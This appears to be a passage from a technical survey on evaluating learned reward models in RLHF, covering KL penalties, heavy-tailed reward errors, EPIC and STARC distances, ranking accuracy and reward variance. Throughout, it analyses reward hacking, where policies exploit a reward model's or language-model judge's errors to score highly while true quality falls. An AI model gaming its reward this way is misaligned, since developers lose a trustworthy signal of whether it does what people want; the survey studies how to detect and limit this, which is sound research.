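A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of them is relevant to a given prompt, that leaves about 2pM. The data contain no information about other answers, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of these 2pM. Once the policy's divergence K from the reference policy exceeds roughly ln(pM), increasing it further brings no benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

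They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward R, and trained learned rewards of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward over all values of n up to 8,192 grew almost linearly with √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 97–99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted equally well. Under both formulas the returns on data are modest. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln M by only 40%. Penalised optimisation, which they approximated by reweighting sampled answers, gave the same pattern. They didn't train policies or use human labels.

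*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have also begun to omit the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not help. The paper proposes penalising the size of the policy gradient instead, which steers training away from narrow peaks in R̂. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar answers, a very narrow peak must be an error. In the paper's experiments, the gradient penalty worked better than a KL penalty and kept policies from exploiting a language-model judge. It does not protect against a broad region of answers that R̂ overrates.

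Another approach is to judge a policy by its largest possible regret. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider every reward within a chosen distance of R̂ and minimise the largest regret that any of them could produce. Their method reached a peak true reward of 1.43, as measured by a separate reward model, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training methods and 0.79 for maximising the worst-case reward. The exact rule for a single prompt spreads probability across answers as a hedge, but it does not account for how rare each answer is in the data. If the allowed distance is 1.2, the total difference between R̂ and R in the example, the resulting policy answers A 42% of the time and C 58%. That is better than always answering C but worse than copying D.

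### Heavy-tailed errors

In the three-answer example, no learned reward exceeds 1.2, so a strong enough KL penalty keeps C rare. If R̂ has no upper bound, the penalty can fail at any strength. Whether it fails depends on the tail of the learned reward, meaning the probability q(t) that an answer from the reference policy scores above a high threshold t. The tail is heavy if q(t) eventually exceeds every exponential curve exp(−kt) with k > 0.

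Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with a heavy tail some policies have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The construction is simple:

1. Choose a very high threshold t.
2. Raise the probability of scoring above t from q(t) to c/t.
3. Scale down the probabilities of all other answers equally.

The average learned reward rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of the answers now scores above t. The KL divergence is approximately

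(c/t) × [ln(c / (t × q(t))) − 1].

If c = 1 and q(t) = 1/t³, a heavy tail, the divergence is 0.013 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00003 nats at t = 1,000,000, so a gain of at least one point requires almost no divergence when t is large. If q(t) = exp(−t) instead, an exponential tail, the divergence stays near 1 nat however high t is.

If the extreme scores come from errors, the true reward hardly changes. At t = 1,000 the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.9% of the time and gives answers that the reward model greatly overrates the other 0.1%. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Such policies exist, but training does not necessarily produce them. True reward may still improve when training raises both the learned reward and the divergence.

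A small ε doesn't rule out heavy tails, because dividing every error by the same factor reduces ε but leaves the tail heavy. Suppose R has a range of 1 and the errors exceed t with probability (0.001/t)³ for every t above 0.001. Their average, ε, is then 0.0015, an eighth of its value in the three-answer example. The average squared error is tiny too. Yet gaining one point of learned reward by the construction at t = 1,000 takes only 0.034 nats of KL divergence. If the errors were a thousand times larger, it would take 0.013.

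The guarantee based on ε still holds in this case, but the KL penalty fails to keep the coverage ratio small. The policy raises the probability of an extreme error from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻³, so its coverage ratio is at least 10¹⁵. The KL divergence includes only the logarithm of that factor, about 35, weighted by the 10⁻³ probability of such an error, so the contribution is only about 0.035. A tester could not find such errors by sampling from D.

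Whether real reward models have heavy tails is an empirical question. A finite set of possible answers can't produce a true heavy tail, but scores can follow a heavy-tailed curve over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the reference policy and raised the average learned reward by only about 0.02. High-scoring gibberish like that described earlier doesn't imply a heavy tail, because the reference policy may almost never produce it. Their search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts, and both models are small by current standards.

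If the errors have light tails and are independent of R, and R has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. An example from Kwa and colleagues shows that light tails may not be enough without independence. In it, R follows a standard normal distribution, and R̂ is exact when R is below −1 or above 1 but has normal errors with standard deviation 2 in between. The errors average zero at every level of R, but the highest learned rewards come mostly from mediocre answers with large errors. Answers with R̂ above 1 have an average true reward of 0.74, and those with R̂ above 4 only 0.32. At still higher thresholds the average recovers, but it only approaches 1, whereas with independent errors of the same size it would grow without limit. Dependence of this kind could explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, even if their reward models had light-tailed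 errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis of tails to errors that depend on the true reward.

Penalties other than KL can work with heavy-tailed rewards. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses Rényi divergences, a family of measures that respond more strongly than KL to large probability ratios. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, any fixed limit on this kind of divergence also limits the average learned reward.

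Developers can also clip R̂. In the three-answer example, capping all scores at 1 makes A and C tie. The penalised policy then keeps them in their original proportions at any pressure, and its true reward tends to 0.98 instead of zero. This works so well because the cap equals the highest true reward, a value developers may not know. Clipping can do harm when the true reward itself has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading system, which would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a bad one if its rewards were clipped.

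## Distances that ignore harmless differences between rewards

A distance between R̂ and R should be zero if optimising either one always leads to the same policies. The normalised error lacks this property because changes of scale and offset raise it. Aligning R̂ with R corrects for those two changes, but tasks with many steps allow another harmless change that can affect the reward differently at each step.

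### Potential shaping

Let the reward depend on the next situation s′ as well as on s and a. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every situation and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A policy gains the discounted potential of each situation when it enters and loses the same amount when it leaves. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that in an endless task with bounded potentials, these gains and losses cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. No policy can influence where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this preserves the ordering of all policies, not just which one is best.

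This example is adapted from *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). A robot can go straight to its destination or stop at a depot on the way. The direct trip earns 1, the trip to the depot earns 0, and the trip from the depot to the destination earns 2. With γ = 0.9, the detour has a return of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the depot is given a potential of 10, the trip to the depot earns 9 and the onward trip earns −8, so the return is still 9 − 0.9 × 8 = 1.8. But if the three trips are equally common in D, the average absolute error is 6.3 and ε is 3.2.

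Shaping is harmless only if training uses the same discount factor as the shaping. With a potential of −10, the two parts of the detour earn −9 and 12, so its return at γ = 0.9 is still 1.8. If the developers train with γ = 0.8, the detour's return is 0.6 and the robot takes the direct trip. With the original rewards and γ = 0.8, the detour's return would have been 1.6 and the robot would have taken it.

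Shaping can also change how quickly a policy learns, which is the main reason developers use it. Two rewards with the same best policy may therefore produce different policies in a short training run.

### How EPIC works

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It ignores positive scaling and potential shaping, which includes adding a constant. They note that any other addition to the reward would change the best policies for some reward in some environment. EPIC has three steps:

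1. Remove the shaping from each reward by computing C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The situations S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws.
2. Compute the Pearson correlation ρ between C(R) and C(R̂) over a coverage distribution, which plays the role of D.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

The first step works because raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers both R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two effects cancel. The correlation is then unaffected by differences in scale and offset. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

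In a one-step task, removing the shaping means subtracting each prompt's average score. This fixes the problem ε has when there are several prompts. In the earlier example, where R̂ swapped the rewards of the two answers to each prompt, ε was below 0.01. After the averages are subtracted, the correlation is −1 and the EPIC distance is 1, its maximum.

The three-answer example has only one prompt, so the first step subtracts a constant, which does not change the correlation. Over D, the covariance of R and R̂ is 0.2440 and their standard deviations are 0.5000 and 0.5023. The correlation is therefore 0.9716, and the distance is √((1 − 0.9716)/2) = 0.119. The policy that maximises R̂ still always answers C and has a regret of 1.

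EPIC can even assign a smaller distance to the worse of two reward models. Suppose another model also scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of −4. Its distance from R is 0.311, more than twice that of R̂, yet optimising it produces the best policy. If the coverage distribution contained the three answers equally often, the distances would be 0.416 for this model and 0.566 for R̂, which would rank them correctly.

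### EPIC's limit on regret

Gleave and colleagues prove that optimising R̂ instead of R costs at most

16 K ‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the reward R over the coverage distribution. K is the largest ratio between the probability of a transition at any single time step under the best policy for R or for R̂ and the probability of that transition under the coverage distribution. K is stricter than the coverage ratio, which averages over time.

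In the three-answer example, K is 100 and ‖R‖₂ is 0.70, so the limit is 16 × 100 × 0.70 × 0.119, or about 134. This is roughly 100 times looser than the limit from ε, which was already too loose to be useful. The theorem does show that, for a fixed K, regret goes to zero as the distance does. It applies to any environment, including those where nobody has tested the reward, as long as the coverage distribution contains the transitions that the two policies make there.

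### Tests of EPIC

The main experiment used a simulated maze in which a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards from numerical labels, from comparisons, and with two versions of a method that infers them from expert demonstrations. They generated all the training data using the known true reward. They estimated each EPIC distance with transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. Then they trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The returns are averages over nine training runs, and higher is better.

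| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Numerical labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, situation only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, situation and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
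| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a low distance produced good policies in both mazes, and ranking the rewards by distance gave the same order under all three coverage distributions. The rewards learned from demonstrations failed in the same way as those in the relearning experiments described earlier. The policies trained alongside them did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on them did not.

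Mirage is a reward that Gleave and colleagues built to make the distance fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The random policy rarely reaches that spot and the expert almost never does. With transitions from the random policy, Mirage therefore has a lower distance than any of the learned rewards, although training on it produces a very bad policy. With transitions from the mixture, the distance detects the difference, because the expert's moves carry the point around the wall and the random moves then take it away from the goal. Gleave and colleagues recommend coverage distributions that are broad but contain only plausible transitions.

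Computing EPIC is much faster than training policies. On a simpler task, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies for the same purpose took about four hours.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) later reported much less favourable results. It studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code and revises it after each round of policy training. For four such systems on 14 simulated robot tasks, the paper measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward. A smaller distance should go with a higher benchmark score, but the rank correlation between the two was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of the 40 combinations of system and task in the first set, and rose in 10.

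The two results are compatible. Average distances in the later study were mostly between 0.2 and 0.45, while those in the maze ran from below 0.1 to above 0.9. EPIC may be able to separate good rewards from terrible ones but not to rank those in between. The later study also took its transitions from competent policies, which is the kind of narrow coverage that hid the flaw in Mirage. Its benchmark scores measured task success or a physical quantity such as distance travelled, rather than return under the supplied reward.

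Missing data are also a problem, because the averages that remove shaping run over all pairs of situations, including transitions that cannot happen. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10-by-10 grid. It has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but a robot moving one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. They simulated rewards that differed only by shaping, so removing the shaping should have given the same value each time. The standard deviation of EPIC's result was 0 with complete data, 2.8 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.4 with 77% missing.

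*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes DARD, a variant that draws next situations from the environment's actual transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose another variant with more averaging terms. Both gave steadier values in the simulation.

### STARC and random outcomes

A tester who knows how the environment behaves can ignore one more change. Suppose an action leads to either of two situations with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both has the same expected value as a reward of 0 in one and 2 in the other, so switching between these rewards doesn't change any policy's expected return. This kind of change is called S′-redistribution. Two rewards order all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution.

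Skalse and colleagues use this fact to define STARC, or standardised reward comparison, a family of distances with three steps:

1. Canonicalise: replace each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Normalise: divide the standard version by its size, which removes the scale. A reward that is zero everywhere stays as it is.
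3. Measure the distance between the results.

One way to canonicalise is to fix some policy π, such as choosing actions at random, and compute

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where V(s) is the expected return of π from situation s, and S′ is the random next situation. The result is the amount by which taking action a and then following π beats following π from the start. Size and distance can both use the root of the sum of squares. With that choice, halving the distance puts it between 0 and 1.

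In the three-answer example, with π answering at random, the average reward is 0.333 under R and 0.733 under R̂. Subtracting each average from its rewards gives (0.667, −0.333, −0.333) and (0.267, −0.733, 0.467). Dividing these vectors by their sizes, 0.816 and 0.909, and taking half the distance between the results gives 0.566.

This equals the EPIC distance for a coverage distribution in which all three answers are equally common, because C counts as much as A in both cases. STARC also allows weighted sums of squares. If the weights and the policy π both follow D, the STARC distance is 0.119, the same as EPIC's, so the higher value comes entirely from the weights.

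### Which regret a distance should limit

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC limits the wrong quantity. Its guarantee limits the lost reward relative to ‖R‖₂, the overall size of the rewards, which may have little to do with what a policy can influence.

Two rewards can have a small EPIC distance even when optimising one gives the worst policy under the other. Suppose a policy chooses left or right, and then a fair coin decides whether it receives 100 or −100. The true reward adds 1 for choosing left, while the learned reward adds 1 for choosing right. Over the four possible outcomes, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.99995 and their EPIC distance is 0.005. Optimising the learned reward means always choosing right, which is the worst policy, so the normalised regret is 1. EPIC's guarantee still holds, but with K = 2 and ‖R‖₂ = 100 it only limits the loss to 16, and the gap between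 the best and worst policies is 1. STARC averages over the coin toss before comparing the rewards, and gives a distance of 1.

The EPIC distance can also be large between equivalent rewards. Suppose the learned reward correctly adds 1 for left but gives the 100 for tails, while the true reward gives it for heads. The two rewards agree about every policy, but the EPIC distance between them is almost exactly 1. Skalse and Abate prove that S′-redistribution alone can bring the EPIC distance between equivalent rewards arbitrarily close to 1, and they give this as their reason for not using EPIC.

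STARC distances come with limits in both directions. Define the worst-case regret as the largest loss of true return from replacing one policy with another that R̂ rates at least as highly, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies. For every STARC distance d, there are positive constants L and U such that

L × d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × d.

The constants depend on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the two rewards. The upper limit covers every step that raises the learned return, so it applies even when training stops early. The lower limit guarantees that when the distance is large, the worst case is also bad. Any other distance with both limits differs from STARC by at most constant factors.

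The worst case may still be far from what happens in training. Fully optimising the reward model that scores C at −4 gives the best policy. But under that model, always answering B has a learned return of 0, and so does a mixture that answers A 80% of the time and C 20%. Switching from the mixture to B loses 0.8 of true reward, so the worst-case regret is 0.8, even though a developer who plans to optimise R̂ fully has no reason to make that switch.

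One argument for EPIC over STARC is that a STARC distance applies to only one environment. Skalse and Abate themselves describe a slippery grid in which a robot that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Two rewards that both favour moving right are equivalent in this grid but exact opposites when the robot moves reliably. The STARC distance between them is therefore 0 in the slippery grid and 1 in the reliable one, whereas EPIC would show a difference in both. Gleave and colleagues add that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, since in some environments actions have no effect and regret is always zero.

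The choice between STARC and EPIC therefore depends mostly on where the reward will be used. STARC is the better choice when developers know the environment in which the policy will operate. EPIC's false alarms may be worth tolerating when the reward has to work in environments they can't sample yet.

### Tests of STARC

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances on randomly generated tasks with 32 situations and four actions, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards. They computed how strongly each distance correlated with the regret of the optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC described above. Using sums of absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Eight of the ten best distances removed both shaping and S′-redistribution.

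The correlation depended heavily on how size and distance were measured. For EPIC's canonicalisation, it fell to 0.052 when the largest absolute value, weighted in the normalisation step, replaced squares. The tasks were also small and had known rewards, so the experiment did not test whether a distance computed from a sample can reveal a rare error.

Their second experiment used sampling to estimate distances between rewards for a simulated robot arm. These distances omit the halving, so they range from 0 to 2. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped version, 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, but the distance to the shaped version should have been 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute the excess to noise, which always adds to a sum of absolute differences. Such estimates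 can rank reward models but can't be used in a guarantee.

STARC needs only the ability to sample the environment's transitions, not a formula for them. In large tasks, the tester must also train a network to estimate V. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this can take about as much computation as training a policy, which reward distances were meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues consider the sampling requirement minor, because anyone who can run reinforcement learning can already sample the transitions.

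### Rare errors and the choice of measure

Distances that ignore harmless changes don't count them as errors, as absolute error does. But they are no better at detecting rare errors, and weighting all answers equally helps only when there are few answers. Suppose a prompt has a billion possible answers, half with true reward 1 and half with 0. R̂ is exact except that it scores one of the zero-reward answers slightly above 1. The STARC distance, computed with equal weights and sums of squares, is about 0.00003, yet the policy that maximises R̂ has a regret of 1. The upper limit on regret still holds, but only because U is above 30,000 in this task.

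A version of STARC that uses the largest absolute value in both the normalising and measuring steps would give a large distance here. Its U is at most 2 in a one-step task with a single prompt. But computing this distance requires finding the largest difference, which random sampling can't reliably do.

| | Normalised error ε | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores | Nothing | Positive scaling and shaping | Positive scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution |
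| Requires | True rewards on cases from D | True rewards on a broad set of transitions | True rewards and samples of the environment's transitions |
| Limits | Regret, given the coverage ratios | Regret, given K and the size of R | Worst-case normalised regret, from above and below |
| Three-answer example | 0.012 | 0.119 | 0.566 with equal weights, 0.119 with weights from D |
| Best suited to | Rewards on a shared, fixed scale | Rewards meant for several or unknown environments | Rewards meant for one environment that testers can sample |

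All three distances require values of the true reward, so *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends reward distances mainly for datasets that contain them. When true rewards are hard to obtain, Gleave and colleagues suggest using a limited number of labels to build one good substitute for the true reward, then comparing every reward model with it. These distances obey the triangle inequality, so a model's distance from R is at most its distance from the substitute plus the substitute's distance from R.

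Most of the difference between EPIC and STARC disappears for a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt. No random event follows the answer, so there is no S′-redistribution to remove, and V is the average reward for the prompt. Both methods subtract that average, remove the scale and compare what is left. The remaining choice is how much weight to give each answer. In the three-answer example, changing only the weights moves the distance from 0.119 to 0.566.

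## Ranking accuracy and other scores as predictors of the trained policy

Developers of language models seldom have values of the true reward, so they usually report ranking accuracy rather than ε or a reward distance. Ranking accuracy is the share of compared answers that the learned reward puts in the right order. As Shang and colleagues point out, measuring it requires only preference labels, which human raters can supply. Ranking accuracy is also unaffected by harmless changes of scale and offset, so the reward models 2R and R + 5 both score 100%.

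In the three-answer example, ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that R̂ orders correctly, among pairs drawn independently from D whose true rewards differ. A and B make up 49.0% of all draws, and R̂ orders them correctly. A and C make up 0.99%, and R̂ orders them incorrectly. The ranking accuracy is therefore 0.490/0.500 = 98.0%, even though C, the answer with the highest learned reward, is worthless.

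This figure depends on how testers choose the pairs. If they compared A with C as often as with B, it would be 50%. If every test question paired A with three bad answers drawn from D, R̂ would put A first 94.2% of the time, because C would appear in the other 5.8% of questions. Making C rarer reduces the ranking error, just as it reduces ε. If C has probability p, R̂ misorders a fraction of about 2p of the pairs, so a reward model that selects a bad answer can have an accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%.

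Accuracy can predict over-optimisation well if errors are spread evenly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, assume that R̂ equals R plus independent noise and that both are normally distributed over the answers. A fixed share of any rise in learned reward is then real. They calculate numerically how this share depends on accuracy, but the relationship has a simple form:

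real share = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5)).

An accuracy of 75% means that half of the rise is real, and an accuracy of 98.0% means that 99.6% is. In the three-answer example, none of the rise is real, because the whole error is on one answer. Wen and colleagues also found reward models that did not fit the formula. As best-of-n sampling got stronger, true reward hardly fell for some pairs of learned and true reward, but fell noticeably for others with similar accuracy.

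### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. They scored each policy by its gain in true reward, as a fraction of the gain from optimising the true reward directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this score was 0.75 with best-of-n and 0.61 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. But reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality.

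The most predictive pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the order of the best answers matters more, as the order of A and C does at high optimisation pressure.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each one to pick the best of 16 answers from a single 8-billion-parameter language model on tasks that included mathematics, programming and factual questions. Benchmark scores and average task results had a Pearson correlation of 0.87.

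They also trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models. The initial policy averaged 54.1 points over nine sets of tasks, and a comparable model trained by direct preference optimisation averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that averaged close to 60.3. A developer could therefore use the benchmark to rule out poor reward models but not to choose among decent ones.

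This held only for reward models that shared the policy's lineage and were trained on similar prompts. Others did much worse, even some with top benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using that reward model itself. Switching to another benchmark would not have helped much, since the 17 reward models' scores on five sets of tests had pairwise correlations of 0.89 to 0.98.

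The PPO results may also make the weaker reward models look better than they are. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best task results from runs with various settings. This leaves out any decline after the peak, which a developer without such results might not notice in time.

Best-of-n is probably easier to predict because it stays closer to the test data. The answers come from a fixed policy, and with 16 of them the coverage ratio is at most 16. PPO has no such limit, and it changes the answers that the reward model scores.

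*PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, reports a similar result for best-of-n. Reward models' scores on PRMB had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the quality of the replies they selected, compared with 0.63 for their scores on RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply that the comparison included only nine reward models, so the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance. Quality was measured by similarity to a counsellor's reference reply, which may miss good replies that are worded differently.

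### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A policy can do badly even when R̂ ranks every pair correctly, because policy gradient also depends on the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues measure these gaps by the reward variance, which is the variance of R̂ over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

Var[R̂(x, y)] = ½ E[(R̂(x, y) − R̂(x, y′))²],

where y and y′ are independent draws from the policy. It is high when R̂ clearly separates the answers that the policy is likely to give.

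Suppose a reward model gave A, B and C the scores 1, 0.99 and 0. It ranks A above both bad answers, so its ranking accuracy is 100%, and its scores have the same range as the true reward. But for a policy that starts from D, the reward variance is 0.0098, compared with 0.25 for the true reward, and almost all of it comes from C. Policy gradient therefore shifts the odds from B to A about 100 times more slowly than with the true reward. After one unit of training time, the true reward is 0.496, compared with 0.61 under the original R̂.

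Razin and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The time policy gradient needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the initial policy's reward variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The result covers gains in both true and learned reward and applies to ordinary language models, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

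For a simpler policy with a separate adjustable score for each answer, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model only has to give one good answer a much higher score than all the others. Another result is that no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy, because a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers may give nearly equal scores to another's.

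They tested these results on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons that ArmoRM had labelled, varying the share of prompts whose answers came from the initial policy rather than a public dataset. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. The table gives the properties of four of the six and of the true reward, after rescaling to a common scale.

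| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training answers from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one learned reward even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the true reward.

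After one training pass, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only six reward models and Razin and colleagues had built one of them to be perfectly accurate but to improve the policy slowly.

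High variance isn't enough either. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in learned reward for every policy tested, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

A trained policy can therefore perform poorly for two reasons. If R̂ scores the wrong answers higher, learned reward rises while true reward stalls or falls, and the developer should stop training earlier or correct R̂. If R̂ gives the likely answers nearly equal scores, both rewards barely change, and longer training may help. Only the first problem affects best-of-n, which uses the order of the scores and ignores the size of the gaps between them. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

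### Checking the reasons behind a choice

Some reward models are language models that write out a judgement before they name the better answer, and they can name the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly picks the more sympathetic of two replies, but its written judgement bases the choice on that reply's bulleted list. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to write lists instead of becoming more sympathetic.

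To detect this, they had Gemini-3-Pro, a large language model, write a reference explanation for each comparison and check whether the reward model's reasons matched it. Their fidelity score is the share of comparisons in which the reward model made the right choice and gave matching reasons. Label accuracy is the share with the right choice, regardless of the reasons.

Two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, differed by at most 0.6 percentage points in label accuracy on each of three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, programming and general ability. The one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that didn't match, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

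Across seven reward models, the trained policy's average test result had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with label accuracy and 0.92 to 0.96 with fidelity, depending on the benchmark. Much of this difference comes from one failed run, which used RRM-32B. The published scores of the other six reward models give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still predicts better, but the claim that label accuracy is nearly useless depends on the RRM-32B run.

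The six also include a small counterexample. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B further on labels alone, its fidelity on HelpSteer3 fell from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the average result of the policy trained with it rose from 59.1 to 59.4.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the fidelity score has another weakness, because a choice may have several valid reasons. They think this matters little in practice, because the reasons that strong language models give mostly match the references. But a model that reasons like Gemini-3-Pro has an advantage when Gemini-3-Pro writes the references and checks the matches. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest rate of mismatched reasons on all three benchmarks.

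### Discounting harmless mistakes

Ranking accuracy treats every misordered pair alike, although errors can be harmful, benign or even beneficial to training. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy that does not penalize some benign errors. It counts a comparison as correct if R̂ scores the worse answer below either the better one or the policy's average learned reward. Training usually makes answers scored below that average rarer, even when R̂ misorders the pair.

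In the three-answer example, harm-aware accuracy is still 98.0%, because C's score of 1.2 is far above the initial policy's average of 0.507. The new measure can also be too lenient, because it does not count some cases in which R̂ underrates the best answer.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on each of 13 reward models. ArmoRM again stood in for the true reward. The gain in true reward usually had a higher rank correlation with harm-aware accuracy than with ordinary accuracy. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also tended to give a gain closer to the best of the 13 than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But no correlation reached 0.4, and some were negative. Results were similar with another dataset, another stand-in for the true reward, and a GPT model as the judge.

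They also tried giving more weight to comparisons between answers the policy was likely to produce. This didn't consistently help, so mistakes about unlikely answers were probably not the main reason accuracy predicted so poorly in these experiments. There could still be an answer like C among the unlikely ones, since a short training run may never reach it.

Findings partly conflict on which answers to use when measuring a reward model's accuracy. The failures that Razin and colleagues saw suggest using the policy's own answers, but Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from doing so. The difference may come from how each group made its reward models. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which makes a reward model worse on all kinds of answer. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the training answers, so their reward models were good on some answers and bad on others.

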